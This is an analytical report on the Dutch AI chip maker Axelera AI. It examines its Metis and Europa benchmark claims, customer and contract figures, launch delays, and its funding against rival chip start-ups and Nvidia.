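The slides are from Eleftheriou's talk in *Beyond the Edge*. On Axelera's forum, Bergeron, writing as AlbertaBeef (2026), asked in *Reproducing the FPS/W benchmark claim* how the company had obtained the product-page figures. An employee replied that the 3,200 was probably the speed of the chip alone, without preparing images or moving data to and from the host, and that the 614 was likely measured the same way. The employee promised to confirm the method, but the discussion ended without an answer. Axelera did tell Bergeron that its per-watt figure excludes the module's memory and its connection to the host.

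A chip-only figure is useful to a manufacturer that designs its own circuit board around a bare Metis chip. For buyers of a finished module, the *Model Zoo* figures are more useful because they start from a compressed video and include the host's work. The two figures differ less for heavier models. For YOLOv5m, another object detector, Axelera AI's *Metis® AIPU Benchmarks* gives a chip-only speed of 456 pictures a second, and the *Model Zoo* gives 447 for the full-size card.

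On the same benchmark page, Axelera lists an unnamed competitor at 156 pictures a second on YOLOv5m, about a third of the speed of Metis. Axelera measured its own chip on a fast Intel desktop computer and took the competitor's speeds from public sources, so the two sides may differ in host computer, software and number of pictures processed at once. Axelera AI's *Why Metis outperforms competitors up to 5x in benchmarks* states that the company took its measurements in its own laboratories.

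Standard tests are meant to remove such differences. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) sets a minimum accuracy for each model and separates four situations: one request at a time, several streams at once, requests arriving at a server, and a large batch with no deadline. A chip can do well on large batches and badly on single requests. Covision's response times resemble the single-request situation, and Axelera's figure of 3,200 is closer to the large-batch one.

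The price comparison for Metis also depends on which speed Axelera used. The company advertises 16.4 images per second per dollar on ResNet-50. If that is based on 3,200 images per second, the implied price is about $195. At that price, the 1,825 images per second listed in the *Model Zoo* would be 9.4 per dollar.

### Europa

Covision could not get a Europa in time for its study, and no independent test of the chip seems to have appeared since. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) includes Axelera among more than a hundred accelerators, but it collects announced peak figures, and its Axelera entry is for an early test core.

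On its Europa page, Axelera AI reports that the chip processes 13,168 images a second with ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 pixels, based on internal testing. It doesn't state how many images the chip processed at once, which host it used or whether the figure includes the host's work. The speed corresponds to 108 TOPS, or 17% of Europa's peak, compared with 12% of Metis's peak for the best Metis result. Europa may use more of its computing capacity, or Axelera may have tested it under more favorable conditions.

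| Model | Europa, pictures per second | "Competitor 3" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13,168 | 10,538 | 1.2 |
| YOLOv5m | 1,870 | 1,001 | 1.9 |
| YOLOv5s | 4,011 | 1,354 | 3.0 |
| YOLOv8s | 2,850 | 1,788 | 1.6 |
| YOLOv8l | 975 | 512 | 1.9 |

Axelera also claims three to five times the performance per dollar of its competition. For ResNet-50, it gives 26.3 images a second per dollar for Europa and 5.3 for the competitor. Dividing each product's speed by its speed per dollar implies prices of about $500 for Europa and $2,000 for the competitor, so most of the advantage comes from price. The advantage would shrink if the $500 is for a bare chip and the $2,000 for a finished card, and Axelera doesn't specify whether it compared chips or cards.

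### The models that failed

Axelera's current software runs two of the six models that failed in Covision's test. The *Model Zoo* lists EfficientNet-B0 at 1,386 images per second and MobileNetV3-Small at 4,138. Axelera listed EfficientNet-B0 as supported in June 2025, more than a year before Covision reported that it failed. MobileNetV3 already ran in version 1.6 of the software, though Axelera warned in the release notes for versions 1.6 and 1.9 of lower accuracy on some combinations of computers and cards.

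Baltieri and Peruzzi don't name the software version they used. If they did have a four-chip card, they probably used version 1.5 or later, since version 1.5 added support for those cards in November 2025 (Spanner, 2025, *Voyager SDK v1.5*). By then, EfficientNet-B0 had been on Axelera's list for five months. In that case, the failure more likely came from Covision's copy of the model or its conversion settings, since two models with the same name can contain slightly different operations. A customer could run into the same trouble, so the result is still relevant to how easy Metis is to use.

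The other four models are not in the *Model Zoo*, but it includes a smaller relative of ResNeXt-101 that processes 421 pictures a second. Version 1.9 added beta versions of larger relatives of ViT-Tiny, written in AxScript, so ViT-Tiny could probably be added too. These transformers run much more slowly than convolutional networks. DINOv2-S, which has about as many weights as ResNet-50, processes 131 pictures a second when Metis handles them one at a time, and the largest of the new models processes only 9.

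A model that runs on Metis may still lose accuracy. ResNet-50 keeps 99.7% of its original score, above Del Maffeo's figure of 99%, but YOLO26n-pose, which locates people's joints, keeps only 89%. Some of this loss is a general problem with 8-bit numbers. On the A5000, for example, MobileNetV3-Small lost 53 percentage points of accuracy with Nvidia's own quantization tool.

Conversion settings can matter even more. Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO models, reports in its guide *Axelera AI Export and Deployment* that the small YOLO26 detector running on Metis scores 0.453 with the default setting and 0.212 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who chose the second setting would have a fast detector that misses many objects.

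Language models run slowly on Metis. Qwen3-8B produces 2.7 tokens a second on a 16 GB card, slower than most people read. At one byte per weight, the chip reads about 22 GB of weights a second and uses around 0.02% of its peak arithmetic speed. Europa's limit for a model of this size is 25 tokens a second, about nine times as high.

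## Commercial record: customers, product dates and contracts

Axelera has announced customer counts several times but doesn't appear to have published its revenue, so outsiders have to judge its sales from indirect evidence. By September 2026 it had more than 600 customers. Its second chip began shipping that month, eleven weeks later than the company had promised.

### From 350 customers to 600

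| Date | Count | Axelera's description |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 350 | Customers |
| February 2026 | 500 | "Ships to its 500th global customer" |
| May 2026 | More than 500 | "Customers and partners" |
| September 2026 | More than 600 | Customers |

The November count comes from *Podcast EP318* (Nenni, 2025), an interview with Del Maffeo. The September count comes from *Axelera AI takes on Nvidia with its new Europa chip* (Vels, 2026). The May wording is in *Introduction of Axelera AI* (Vieville, 2026), the sales slides for the European Space Agency event.

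On these figures, Axelera gained about 50 customers a month between November and February and only 15 a month after that. The drop is probably exaggerated. The company said in February that its customer base had more than tripled in a year, according to NL Times' *Eindhoven’s Axelera AI raises €211 million for energy-efficient AI chips* (2026), which means it had fewer than 170 customers in February 2025. Growth from there to 600 averages roughly 23 a month, so the November figure was most likely out of date when the podcast appeared. Growth since February still looks a little slower than that average, although "more than 600" is not an exact count.

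It is also unclear who counts as a customer. Vieville's slide includes partners, which may be software firms that have never bought chips in quantity. Peddie writes in *Axelera secures $250M* that the early buyers of Metis were mostly developers and people building prototypes, though some companies were using it in production by February.

Axelera could have hundreds of customers and earn very different amounts, depending on how many have moved from prototypes to production. If 600 customers each bought one $250 card to try, it would earn $150,000. If 20 of them each built 5,000 machines a year with one $150 chip per machine, it would earn $15 million a year, a hundred times as much.

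Axelera's accounts imply a loss of about €31 million in 2024. If half of each sale is left after paying for the chips, Axelera would need another €62 million of sales a year to cover a loss of that size. Spread over 600 customers, that is about €100,000 each, far more than a laboratory buying one development kit would spend. At the price of about $195 implied by Axelera's own performance-per-dollar figure, €100,000 would buy roughly 600 Metis chips.

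Repeat orders would be better evidence than a customer count, because a manufacturer that comes back for 5,000 more chips has tested the first batch and decided to keep using them. IO+ described turning first deployments into larger, repeat orders as the company's next step, which suggests that many customers hadn't yet placed such orders in October 2026. The number of chips shipped and the share of sales from the ten largest customers would also help, but Axelera hasn't published either of these or its repeat orders.

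Dutch law lets small and medium-sized companies omit turnover from their published accounts. One test of size is whether a company has 250 employees. Axelera now reports more than that, so its revenue may become public within a few years.

### A pipeline of $1.5 billion

The largest sales figure reported for Axelera is more than $1.5 billion, in ServerNews' *Axelera AI начала поставки ИИ-чипов Europa для высокоэффективного инференса* (2026), a Russian report on the September launch. This is probably the total value of the deals Axelera's salespeople are pursuing, rather than of signed contracts. The Russian phrase means "total portfolio of orders", but it is likely a translation of "pipeline".

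Axelera had previously reported a business pipeline of more than $100 million when it announced its Series B in June 2024, according to the University of Bristol. A company with $1.5 billion of signed orders would also have little reason to mention supply contracts worth tens of millions, as Axelera did in the same month.

If the figure is a sales pipeline, it grew about 15-fold in 27 months. That growth is encouraging, but salespeople decide which potential deals to count, and a single data-centre deal can be worth more than hundreds of deals with camera makers. If Axelera won a tenth of the $1.5 billion and delivered it over five years, those sales would bring in an average of $30 million a year.

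### Where Metis is in use

Axelera AI's press release *Axelera Announces Europa AIPU, Setting New Industry Benchmark for AI Accelerator Performance* (2025) gives the clearest accounts of named users and quotes several of them.

SURF, which provides computing services to Dutch universities, has installed Metis in its Experimental Technologies Platform, where researchers try out new kinds of hardware. A test platform needs only a few cards. Valeriu Codreanu, who runs high-performance computing at SURF, said the organisation was also exploring Europa.

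Advantech, a Taiwanese maker of industrial computers, has built Metis into products for factory automation and what it calls intelligent infrastructure. Joey Hsu, a director there, said that performance and reliability had exceeded expectations but gave no measurements. Del Maffeo used to work for Advantech, which may have made the company more willing to consider Metis. SECO, an Italian company in the same business, added Metis to its range of edge AI products in 2025.

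Advantech and SECO are better evidence of demand than SURF. A computer maker has to design the chip into a product, test it and support it for years, which it wouldn't do if it expected nobody to want the chip. But it can still list a computer that doesn't sell. The end users are the factories and shops that buy these computers, and Axelera names none of them in its release.

Two other organisations quoted in the release were at an earlier stage. E4, an Italian builder of computer systems, was testing Metis. Cineca, which runs supercomputers for Italian universities, was "ready to host and validate" Europa.

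### Promised and actual dates

Metis took longer to reach the market than Del Maffeo's account suggests. He told Vels that Axelera delivered its first product to customers "in just 18 months". Axelera AI (2023) announced the first shipment, to customers in an early-access programme, in September 2023, 26 months after the company was incorporated in July 2021. According to the same announcement, the tape-out was eight months earlier, around January 2023, so 18 months fits the time taken to finish the design better than the time taken to deliver the product. The commercial launch followed in November 2024, 14 months after the first shipment.

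In October 2025 Axelera AI promised that shipments of Europa and its plug-in card would begin in the first half of 2026. At the time of the funding round, Del Maffeo still planned to launch Europa before June. Peddie dates the commercial launch to 15 September.

The schedule was tight from the beginning. Peddie reported in his article on the round that Axelera expected the first silicon samples of Europa in the second quarter of 2026. A company normally needs months after receiving samples to find faults, finish the software and build up stock. Perhaps Axelera meant only that selected customers would have samples by June, as with the early shipments of Metis. If so, it may have kept its promise, but there seems to be no public record of such a delivery.

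Axelera launched the range it had described. Buyers can get Europa as a bare chip, on a small card called the Edge 232p, or on a larger four-chip card called the Server 250p.

Titania's date is less settled. Axelera's announcements give 2028, but IO+ reported 2027 and Vieville wrote "2027/8". These dates are compatible if Axelera sends out the first samples in 2027 and ordinary customers get the chip in 2028, a gap as long as the one between Metis's first samples and its wider release.

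### What a few months' delay costs

At the 2024 rate of loss, the eleven-week delay between the end of June and the launch cost Axelera about €6.6 million. The figure is probably nearer €9 million now, since the staff has grown from about 180 to 250. That is about 4% of the February round, so the company could easily afford it. At the end of 2023, when its equity had nearly run out, a delay of the same length could have put it out of business.

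Axelera would have paid most of that money anyway. Its loss was the profit on chips it would have sold in those weeks. That profit is small for a new product, because customers spend months testing a chip before they order many.

A chip supplier that misses a customer's deadline can lose years of sales. Suppose a robot maker chooses its chip in July, then builds 5,000 robots a year for six years, with one chip in each. It would be unlikely to switch suppliers partway through, because that would require a new circuit board, new software and new safety tests. A supplier whose chip arrived in September would therefore miss 30,000 sales. At about $500 each, the price Axelera's figures imply for Europa, those sales would be worth about $15 million. Whether Axelera has lost any such contract is unknown.

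When a company announces a chip eleven months before it ships, customers may put off buying the old one. That could explain some of the slower growth after February, although makers of cameras that need a 10-watt chip can't use Europa and so have no reason to wait for it.

The delay also left Axelera with fewer sales to show investors. Dina reported the $400 million talks only ten weeks after the launch, too soon for many customers to have tested Europa and ordered it in volume. If Europa had launched at the start of June, investors would have had almost six months of sales to examine.

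### Dell, Supermicro and SiPearl

Axelera launched Europa with two server makers, Dell and Supermicro. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Axelera AI lance une puce pour l'inférence IA*, the company lists its Edge 232p card as validated in one system from each, the Dell XE5 and the Supermicro 111AD. Validation generally means that the card fits, gets enough power and cooling, and works with the machine's software. This removes a practical obstacle for a company that already buys from Dell, but it doesn't commit Dell to buying any cards. Both validations are for the single-chip card, although the four-chip card is the one Axelera designed for servers.

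Axelera's list of partners also includes HPE, Lenovo, Advantech and others. The company already counted Dell, Lenovo and Advantech in its "ecosystem" in June 2025, when it sold only Metis, but a customer can now name a specific server model.

Axelera is selling these customers lower power use more than speed. It claims up to six times as many tokens per second per watt as some GPU systems. On Qwen3 32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights, it reports 11 tokens a second, about a sixth slower than the 13.2 it reports for the comparison system. That is close to the hardware's limit. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 16 GB, all of which must be read to generate each token, and Europa's memory can deliver that 12.5 times a second.

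On 3 December 2026 Axelera announced another server, developed with SiPearl, a French company that designs general-purpose processors. SiPearl's 80-core Rhea1, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, runs the operating system and prepares the data, while Europa runs the AI model. The partners are aiming at public institutions and companies that want control over their own AI systems, according to Telecompaper's *SiPearl and Axelera to launch sovereign AI server*. GeekRadar's *SiPearl and Axelera pair European chip designs in an AI inference server* (2026) reported that the first deliveries were due within days and wider sales in 2027, with no price yet.

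### The AI-factory contracts

In September Axelera also reported supply contracts worth tens of millions of dollars for AI factories, according to IO+. This is the company's most concrete sales claim but also its least documented, since the public accounts omit the buyer's name, the number of chips, the delivery dates and the cancellation terms.

A sum of $20 million would matter to Axelera. At about $500 a chip, it would buy 40,000 Europas, which together would draw at most 1.8 megawatts and fit in a fairly modest data centre. The number of chips is lower if the contracts are for complete servers. If the contracts include Titania, Axelera can't receive some of the money before 2027 or 2028.

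"AI factory" may be a clue to the buyer, because it is also the EU's official name for a network of publicly funded computing centres. Cineca, which offered to host Europa and works with Axelera in the DARE project, takes part in one of them, IT4LIA. It is therefore a plausible customer, though there is no evidence that it has ordered anything. If the buyers are public centres, European governments are buying Axelera's chips as well as funding part of its development and investing in its shares. Such sales would be weaker evidence than private sales that companies prefer Axelera to Nvidia.

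Another possible customer is ÆTHER, a consortium that plans to use chips from Axelera and SiPearl in "gigafactories", the EU's name for much larger AI data centres. In July, it had only applied to take part in a coming European Commission tender, and it must win the tender and build the site before it needs any chips. The headline of ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026), which says the gigafactories "will receive" the chips, therefore overstates how certain the supply is.

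### Partners, distributors and the Japanese target

Axelera launched its Partner Accelerator Network in June 2025 with more than 15 members. In September 2026, Axelera AI (2026) announced that the network had more than quadrupled in its first year, which puts it above 60 members. It grew from a small base, and joining such a programme usually requires little from a company. The network is useful if its members bring in customers, but Axelera has not published how many.

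Distributors are a firmer kind of partner because they may buy stock. Macnica ATD Europe (2025) became Axelera's first distributor in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2025. It keeps Axelera's products in local warehouses, so engineers can get a card without waiting for a shipment from the manufacturer. However, chips described as "shipped" may not be in use yet, since Axelera may count a chip as sold while it is still in Macnica's warehouse.

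In Japan, Axelera works with Marubun, an electronics trading company founded in 1947, with about 1,200 employees and sales of ¥213.4 billion in its 2025 financial year. Marubun announced on 19 August 2026 that it had signed a reseller contract with Axelera, in *丸文、Axelera AI B.V.と VAR 契約を締結。エッジ AI 分野の技術サポートを強化* (2026). Marubun's engineers act as the customer's main contact from the first trials to mass production. This support probably matters more to a Japanese robot maker than a few extra TOPS, because the robot maker would otherwise have to take its problems to a young company eight time zones away.

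Del Maffeo wants $100 million in revenue from Japan within five years, according to IO+. It isn't clear whether he means $100 million a year by then or $100 million in total. As an annual figure, it equals about 500,000 Metis chips at $195 each, or 200,000 Europas at $500 each. If all of that revenue went through Marubun, it would be around 7% of the company's present sales, at 150 yen to the dollar. Marubun announced no sales target or minimum order, and its release presents only Metis products.

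### Results against the February plans

In February, Axelera named four uses for the money. It has some results for each, but outsiders can check certain results far better than others.

| Use | Result since the round | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Europa has been shipping since September | The date, but not the number of chips |
| Customer support | Staff reached more than 250 by May, up from more than 200 in October 2025 | Total staff only, as reported by the company |
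| Partner network | More than 60 members by September | Individual partners, through their own announcements |
| Software | New Voyager versions and the AxScript language | Most of it, by running the software |

Axelera's software is the easiest to check. According to Peddie, the company has released large parts of it as open source. Its release notes list what each version adds and what still fails, and developers can retest a model that didn't run on Metis in February.

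Manufacturing volume matters most for revenue and is the hardest to judge. Axelera may have ordered a few thousand Europa chips or a few hundred thousand, and either number is consistent with the statement that the chip is shipping. Delivery times at distributors would roughly indicate the volume. The 2026 accounts, due by the end of 2027, may show how much unsold stock the company holds.

Outsiders also cannot tell which results the February money paid for. The partner network had been growing for eight months before the round, and most of the engineering on Europa must also have preceded it, since Axelera announced the chip's full specifications in October 2025.

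## Comparison with other AI chip financings

Axelera AI called the February round "the largest investment ever in an EU AI semiconductor company". That was probably true for private money raised inside the EU, and may still be, but it is not true if large government grants count. The claim no longer holds for Europe as a whole, because Fractile of London raised nearly three times as much in November 2026.

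### Was it the largest?

Axelera limited its claim to the EU, but some journalists extended it to Europe. Dina wrote that Axelera had called the round the largest ever in a European AI chip company, and IO+ used similar words. Sterling called it only "one of the largest" in Europe. Whether the round was the largest depends on which countries, companies and types of funding are counted.

| What counts | Largest by February 2026 | Largest by December 2026 |
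|---|---|---|
| All funding for AI chip designers in the EU | Axelera | Axelera, slightly ahead of Euclyd |
| Only money for shares, EU | Probably Axelera | Axelera or Euclyd |
| EU, with general-purpose processors | Axelera | Axelera |
| EU and Britain | Probably Axelera | Fractile |
| EU, with grants and chips that link processors | Black Semiconductor | Black Semiconductor |

When Axelera raised $250 million in February 2026, no British AI chip company had raised a larger round. Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI chips for data centres, raised $222 million in its largest round, in December 2020, although its lifetime total of about $700 million was higher than Axelera's. Fractile, a London company, raised a larger round nine months after Axelera's. Stanciuc (2026), in *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*, reports a round of $720 million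 and cites the *Financial Times* for the $7 billion valuation. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) gives consistent figures of more than £500 million raised at a valuation of more than £5 billion.

Including makers of general-purpose processors would not change the ranking. SiPearl, Axelera's French partner, completed a €130 million round in 2025, well below Axelera's €211 million. A much wider definition would include Nearfield Instruments, which raised €330 million, according to IO+'s *2026’s biggest Dutch funding rounds all point to AI* (2026). But Nearfield builds machines that inspect chips during manufacturing, so Axelera could reasonably exclude it.

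Financings that include grants are harder to compare with Axelera's round. Black Semiconductor of Aachen, Germany, announced €254.4 million in funding in June 2024, about a fifth more than Axelera's round in euros. According to Sifted's *Black Semiconductor secures €254m in funding to ramp up graphene chip production* (2024), €228.7 million of that was public money, paid over seven years, and only €25.7 million was equity investment. Verdict wrongly describes the whole €254.4 million as public funding.

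Black Semiconductor's grant funding doesn't rule out a comparison with Axelera, since Invest-NL describes Axelera's own round as a mix of equity, debt and grants. A stronger objection to the comparison is that Black Semiconductor doesn't make AI processors. Clarke's *Black Semi raises €250 million for graphene pilot wafer fab* describes its product as graphene-based photonic interfaces, which use light to carry data between chips. AI computers may need such parts, as may many other machines.

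The closest challenger to Axelera's EU record since February is Euclyd, also of Eindhoven. *Euclyd raises €200 million for AI silicon* (Blackwood, 2026) converts Euclyd's September round of more than €200 million to about $231 million, which is about $19 million below Axelera's figure. Both companies gave only a minimum. If Axelera's round included more than about $19 million in loans and grants, and Euclyd's was all for shares, Euclyd has probably made the larger share sale. However, EUCLYD (2026) announced that it had "signed" the round, which doesn't necessarily mean that the investors have paid. If Axelera completes the $400 million round it is discussing, it will clearly hold the EU record.

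### Edge chips and data-centre chips

The table lists the main comparable rounds of 2026. For Hailo, it shows the total raised over several years, because the company's last years of independence are more informative than any one round.

| Date | Company | Sum | Valuation | Main market | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Axelera, Netherlands | More than $250 million | Not public | Edge, moving into servers | Metis on sale, Europa then in development |
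| February | Positron, US | $230 million | More than $1 billion | Data centre | Energy-efficient inference hardware |
| February | Taalas, Canada | $169 million | Not public | Data centre | Chips built for one particular AI model |
| By February | Etched, US | $500 million (reported) | $5 billion (reported) | Data centre | Racks of inference chips |
| May | Fractile, UK | About $220 million | About $1 billion | Data centre | First chip due in 2027 |
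| July | Etched | $300 million | $10.3 billion | Data centre | As above |
| August | Etched | $700 million | $21 billion | Data centre | First rack installed in July |
| September | Euclyd, Netherlands | More than €200 million | Not public | Data centre | Hardware due in 2028 |
| September | SiMa.ai, US | $150 million | $1.45 billion | Edge | Chips for robots and vehicles |
| November | Fractile | $720 million | $7 billion | Data centre | First chip due in 2027 |
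| November | Altair, Israel | $100 million | Not public | Edge | Chips for AI agents on devices |
| Total to 2026 | Hailo, Israel | More than $350 million | More than $1 billion at its peak | Edge | Chips for cameras; Microchip agreed to buy it in July |

Investors have valued data-centre chip companies far more highly than edge chip companies. Even the highest edge valuation in the table, SiMa.ai's, is about a fifth of Fractile's and a fourteenth of Etched's. Hart (2026), in *SiMa.ai Bags $150M at $1.45B Valuation for Edge AI Chips*, reports that SiMa.ai's current chip uses less than 10 watts, which puts it in direct competition with Metis. The valuation gap gives Axelera a financial reason to move into servers, apart from any technical one.

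Positron, which raised almost the same amount in the same month, is the closest guide to Axelera's valuation. Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Raises $230 Million From Arm Holdings, Qatar* (2026) puts Positron's value at more than $1 billion, including the new money, so the new investors received at most 23% of the company. By the same calculation, Fractile sold about 10% in November, and Etched, which raised almost three times as much as Axelera, sold about 3% in August.

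Taalas's $169 million financing is harder to compare because SemiMedia's *Axelera AI raises $250 million to scale Europa inference chips* (2026) mentions it only in a linked headline. A chip built for a single model, like Taalas's, can be very fast, but its owner has to replace it to run a better model. Axelera's Metis and Europa chips can run a different model after a software change.

In February, Sifted reported that Etched was seeking funding at a $5 billion valuation. By June it had raised $800 million over several rounds and had $1 billion in signed contracts, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (2026). Its next round, on 23 July, raised $300 million at a $10.3 billion valuation, according to Reuters' *AI chip startup Etched raises $300 million at $10.3 billion valuation* (2026). Within 26 days, its valuation had doubled to $21 billion.

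Jane Street, a trading firm, was an unusual lead investor for Etched's August round. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, reports that it had already become Etched's first customer and installed a rack in its own data centre. Jane Street can therefore measure the hardware before it invests, which few investors can do. But its order and its investment come from the same firm, so they shouldn't count as two independent endorsements of Etched.

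### What the size of a round can show

A valuation combines the chance that a company succeeds with how much it would then be worth. Ignoring interest and the years of waiting, the relation is roughly:

$$V \approx p \times X$$

In $V = pX$, $V$ is the company's value today, $p$ is its chance of success and $X$ is its value if it succeeds. Fractile's $7 billion valuation could reflect a 10% chance of becoming a $70 billion company, and SiMa.ai's $1.45 billion valuation could reflect a 50% chance of becoming a $2.9 billion one. Investors could therefore value SiMa.ai at about a fifth as much as Fractile even if they thought it five times as likely to succeed.

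A large round is therefore poor evidence of a good product. Fractile's value rose sevenfold between May and November, although it has no chip on sale and, as Stanciuc notes, has yet to demonstrate its promised speed in a production chip. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was interested in becoming an early customer. An order from Anthropic would raise both $p$ and $X$ before anyone had tested a finished chip.

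Round sizes also reflect costs. A company that designs racks, cooling and links between chips needs more money than one that sells a plug-in card, regardless of which product is better.

Hailo is the most worrying comparison for Axelera. Both companies sold efficient chips for cameras and industrial computers, and both raised hundreds of millions of dollars. But Hailo struggled to produce significant revenue, according to Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026). In June it laid off half its workforce. Globes' *Hailo lays off 50% of workforce* (2026) reported that Delek Automotive Systems, an investor, would write off most of its stake, which had been worth 197 million shekels ten weeks earlier, at the end of March.

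Microchip, an American maker of chips for industry and cars, agreed to buy Hailo in July. ServerNews' *Microchip приобрела столкнувшийся с проблемами ИИ-стартап Hailo* (2026) notes that the companies did not publish the terms. Unnamed sources in Globes' *US chipmaker in advanced talks to buy Hailo* (2026) put the price at tens of millions of dollars. At $50 million, the sale would return less than 15 cents for each dollar Hailo had raised.

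The sale of Hailo may not help Axelera much. It removes an independent rival, but customers wary of start-ups can now buy Hailo's chips from a company that has supplied industry for decades.

Investors are still funding edge chips. SiMa.ai raised its $150 million two months after the Hailo deal, with J.P. Morgan and Fidelity among the new investors. Altair, a former Sony subsidiary, raised $100 million in November as it turned to AI agents on edge devices, according to Globes' *Israeli Sony spin-off Altair raises $100m* (2026). Hailo's failure to earn enough therefore looks like a serious warning about the market, but it doesn't prove that every company in it will lose money.

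After the February round, Peddie, whose firm Jon Peddie Research tracks AI processor companies, ranked Axelera 14th of 146 by money raised. A high rank, like a large round, can reflect a good product or a need for a lot of capital. Axelera has probably fallen in the ranking since, because Fractile raised about $940 million in its two 2026 rounds, roughly twice what Axelera has raised in total.

The companies also share investors. Innovation Industries, which led Axelera's round, co-led Euclyd's with Samsung seven months later. Imec.xpand, an early Axelera investor, also took part. Euclyd is aiming for commercial hardware in 2028, a year after the date IO+ gives for Titania, and both companies want to run large models in data centres. BlackRock also invested in Fractile. These investors may expect several companies to succeed, or they may be unsure which will. Their investments show confidence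 in inference chips generally more than a preference for Axelera's design.

### Why a specialist can compete with Nvidia

Axelera's $250 million round equals about five days of Nvidia's research and development spending, which was roughly $18 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026.

The comparison overstates Axelera's disadvantage, because Nvidia's budget covers data-centre processors, networking, graphics cards, cars, robots and a great deal of software. Axelera only has to match what Nvidia spends on the products Axelera's customers would otherwise buy. A camera that looks for scratches doesn't need circuits for drawing video games or links to thousands of other chips, so Axelera can leave these out and design a simpler chip, which costs less.

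Nvidia also has less reason to compete for small markets. Suppose inspection cameras and similar machines need $500 million worth of AI chips a year. At a 50% gross margin, a company that won the whole market would make $250 million a year in gross profit, enough to transform Axelera. The same $500 million in sales would equal about 0.25% of Nvidia's annual revenue, which is more than $200 billion. Nvidia can usually earn more by having its engineers improve its next data-centre chip.

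Peddie calls Axelera's market a "practical niche" because its chips add AI to computers with ordinary processors and don't replace them. A manufacturer can put a card in its existing machine. NL Times attributes the growing demand for on-device chips partly to strained electricity grids and rising energy prices.

This defence is much weaker for Titania. In data centres, Axelera will compete for the customers Nvidia cares about most, and Nvidia can also buy what it lacks. In December 2025, CNBC reported that Nvidia had agreed to pay about $20 billion, roughly 80 times Axelera's February round, for technology and staff from Groq, an inference chip start-up.

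### The case against Axelera's niche

Nvidia's software is a problem for Axelera even where Nvidia's chips are too large or too expensive. Nvidia has spent almost twenty years developing CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. Most developers train their models on Nvidia hardware, and the same code usually runs with few changes on Jetson, Nvidia's range of small computers for robots and cameras. A customer who chooses Axelera has to convert the model and check its accuracy, then do both again whenever the model changes.

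Suppose an Axelera card saves a manufacturer $150 per machine, and converting and testing the model takes one engineer three months at $10,000 a month. The manufacturer has to build 200 machines to recover that $30,000. The expense is trivial for a maker of 5,000 robots, but a factory that wants ten inspection stations would spend less with Nvidia, even if Nvidia's hardware costs more.

Axelera is trying to lower that cost with AxScript, which Peddie presents as a way to carry software from one generation of Axelera chips to the next. AxScript will help most if customers' own engineers use it, because Nvidia's advantage comes largely from the work of people outside Nvidia.

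Metis also competes with cheaper chips. In 2024 Raspberry Pi, which makes small, inexpensive computers, began selling a $70 kit with a 13-TOPS Hailo chip. The chip is more than enough for a single inspection camera, so Metis makes sense mainly when one chip serves many cameras or runs a demanding model.

Ordinary processors are starting to take over some of those jobs too. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm now build AI units into many of their processors, and since 2024 Microsoft has required a unit with at least 40 TOPS for Copilot+ PCs. Running ResNet-50 on 30 pictures a second from one camera takes about 0.25 TOPS. A 40-TOPS unit could therefore serve 16 cameras even at a tenth of its peak, and the buyer would already have paid for it. In Covision's tests, two Qualcomm processors with built-in AI units ran all twelve models, while Metis ran six.

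A separate chip is still useful for heavier models. YOLOv8l needs about 165 billion operations per picture, or 5 TOPS for one camera. The same built-in unit, running at a tenth of its peak, couldn't keep up with that camera, while a Metis card can handle five such cameras. But each new generation of ordinary processors can run heavier models, so Axelera has to stay ahead of them to keep a market for its chips.

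Peddie expects Axelera's success to depend less on TOPS than on mature software, its partner network and steady use in customers' products. That seems right for edge AI, since Hailo's efficient chip and many of the same potential customers were not enough for it to succeed.

### What is European about the chips

The design of Axelera's chips is largely European, as are at least seven of the ten investors in the February round, but TSMC and Samsung manufacture the chips. Axelera presents itself, in Dina's words, as the maker of "Europe’s first fully homegrown AI acceleration platform". It names both manufacturers in the same announcement in which its investors praise European sovereignty.

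European design still gives Europe some control. In January 2025 the US government issued rules that would have limited how many advanced American AI chips countries such as Poland and Portugal could buy. It withdrew them in May, before they took effect. A European designer can choose its own customers, fix its own software and keep supporting a product that an American company might drop. Designing chips in Europe also keeps engineers and their knowledge there, which would be hard to replace in an emergency.

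Governments are funding chip design on this reasoning. The Cabinet Office justified Britain's investment in Fractile partly as a way to reduce dependence on "fragile overseas supply chains". The European Commission has launched a €525 million chip design platform, with grants of up to €16 million for start-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU launches €525M platform to back European chip design start-ups*). A €16 million grant could pay for a set of masks on a fairly advanced process, but the start-up would still need a factory, most likely in Asia, to make the chips.

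A company that designs chips but relies on others to make them can lose its supply, as Huawei did. Its engineers in China designed some of the world's best phone processors, and TSMC made them. In 2020 the US government barred manufacturers from using American technology to make chips for Huawei without a licence, and TSMC stopped supplying it. Axelera is in no such dispute, but the US government could in principle restrict its supply in the same way, because TSMC and Samsung both use American equipment and most chip designers depend on American design software.

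A conflict over Taiwan would be a more general danger. Nvidia also relies on TSMC, so a customer who switches from Nvidia to Metis no longer depends on an American supplier but still depends on a Taiwanese one. Samsung makes Europa, which spreads the risk, but the protection is limited because each manufacturer makes a different chip. If Samsung stopped production, Axelera would have to redo Europa's physical layout for TSMC, buy new masks and test the result, which could easily take more than a year.

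TSMC and Samsung also depend on the Netherlands. ASML, based just outside Eindhoven, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and neither company can replace them. This gives the Netherlands some bargaining power, but a factory in Frankfurt waiting for inspection cards can't use it to get them delivered.

Ownership can also move abroad. SoftBank of Japan bought Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than the company had raised. Del Maffeo wants to list Axelera in North America, and American funds could then gradually buy its shares even if the engineers stayed in Eindhoven and Leuven. The Dutch government can block a takeover of a company with sensitive technology, but blocking a takeover doesn't help a company that runs out of money.

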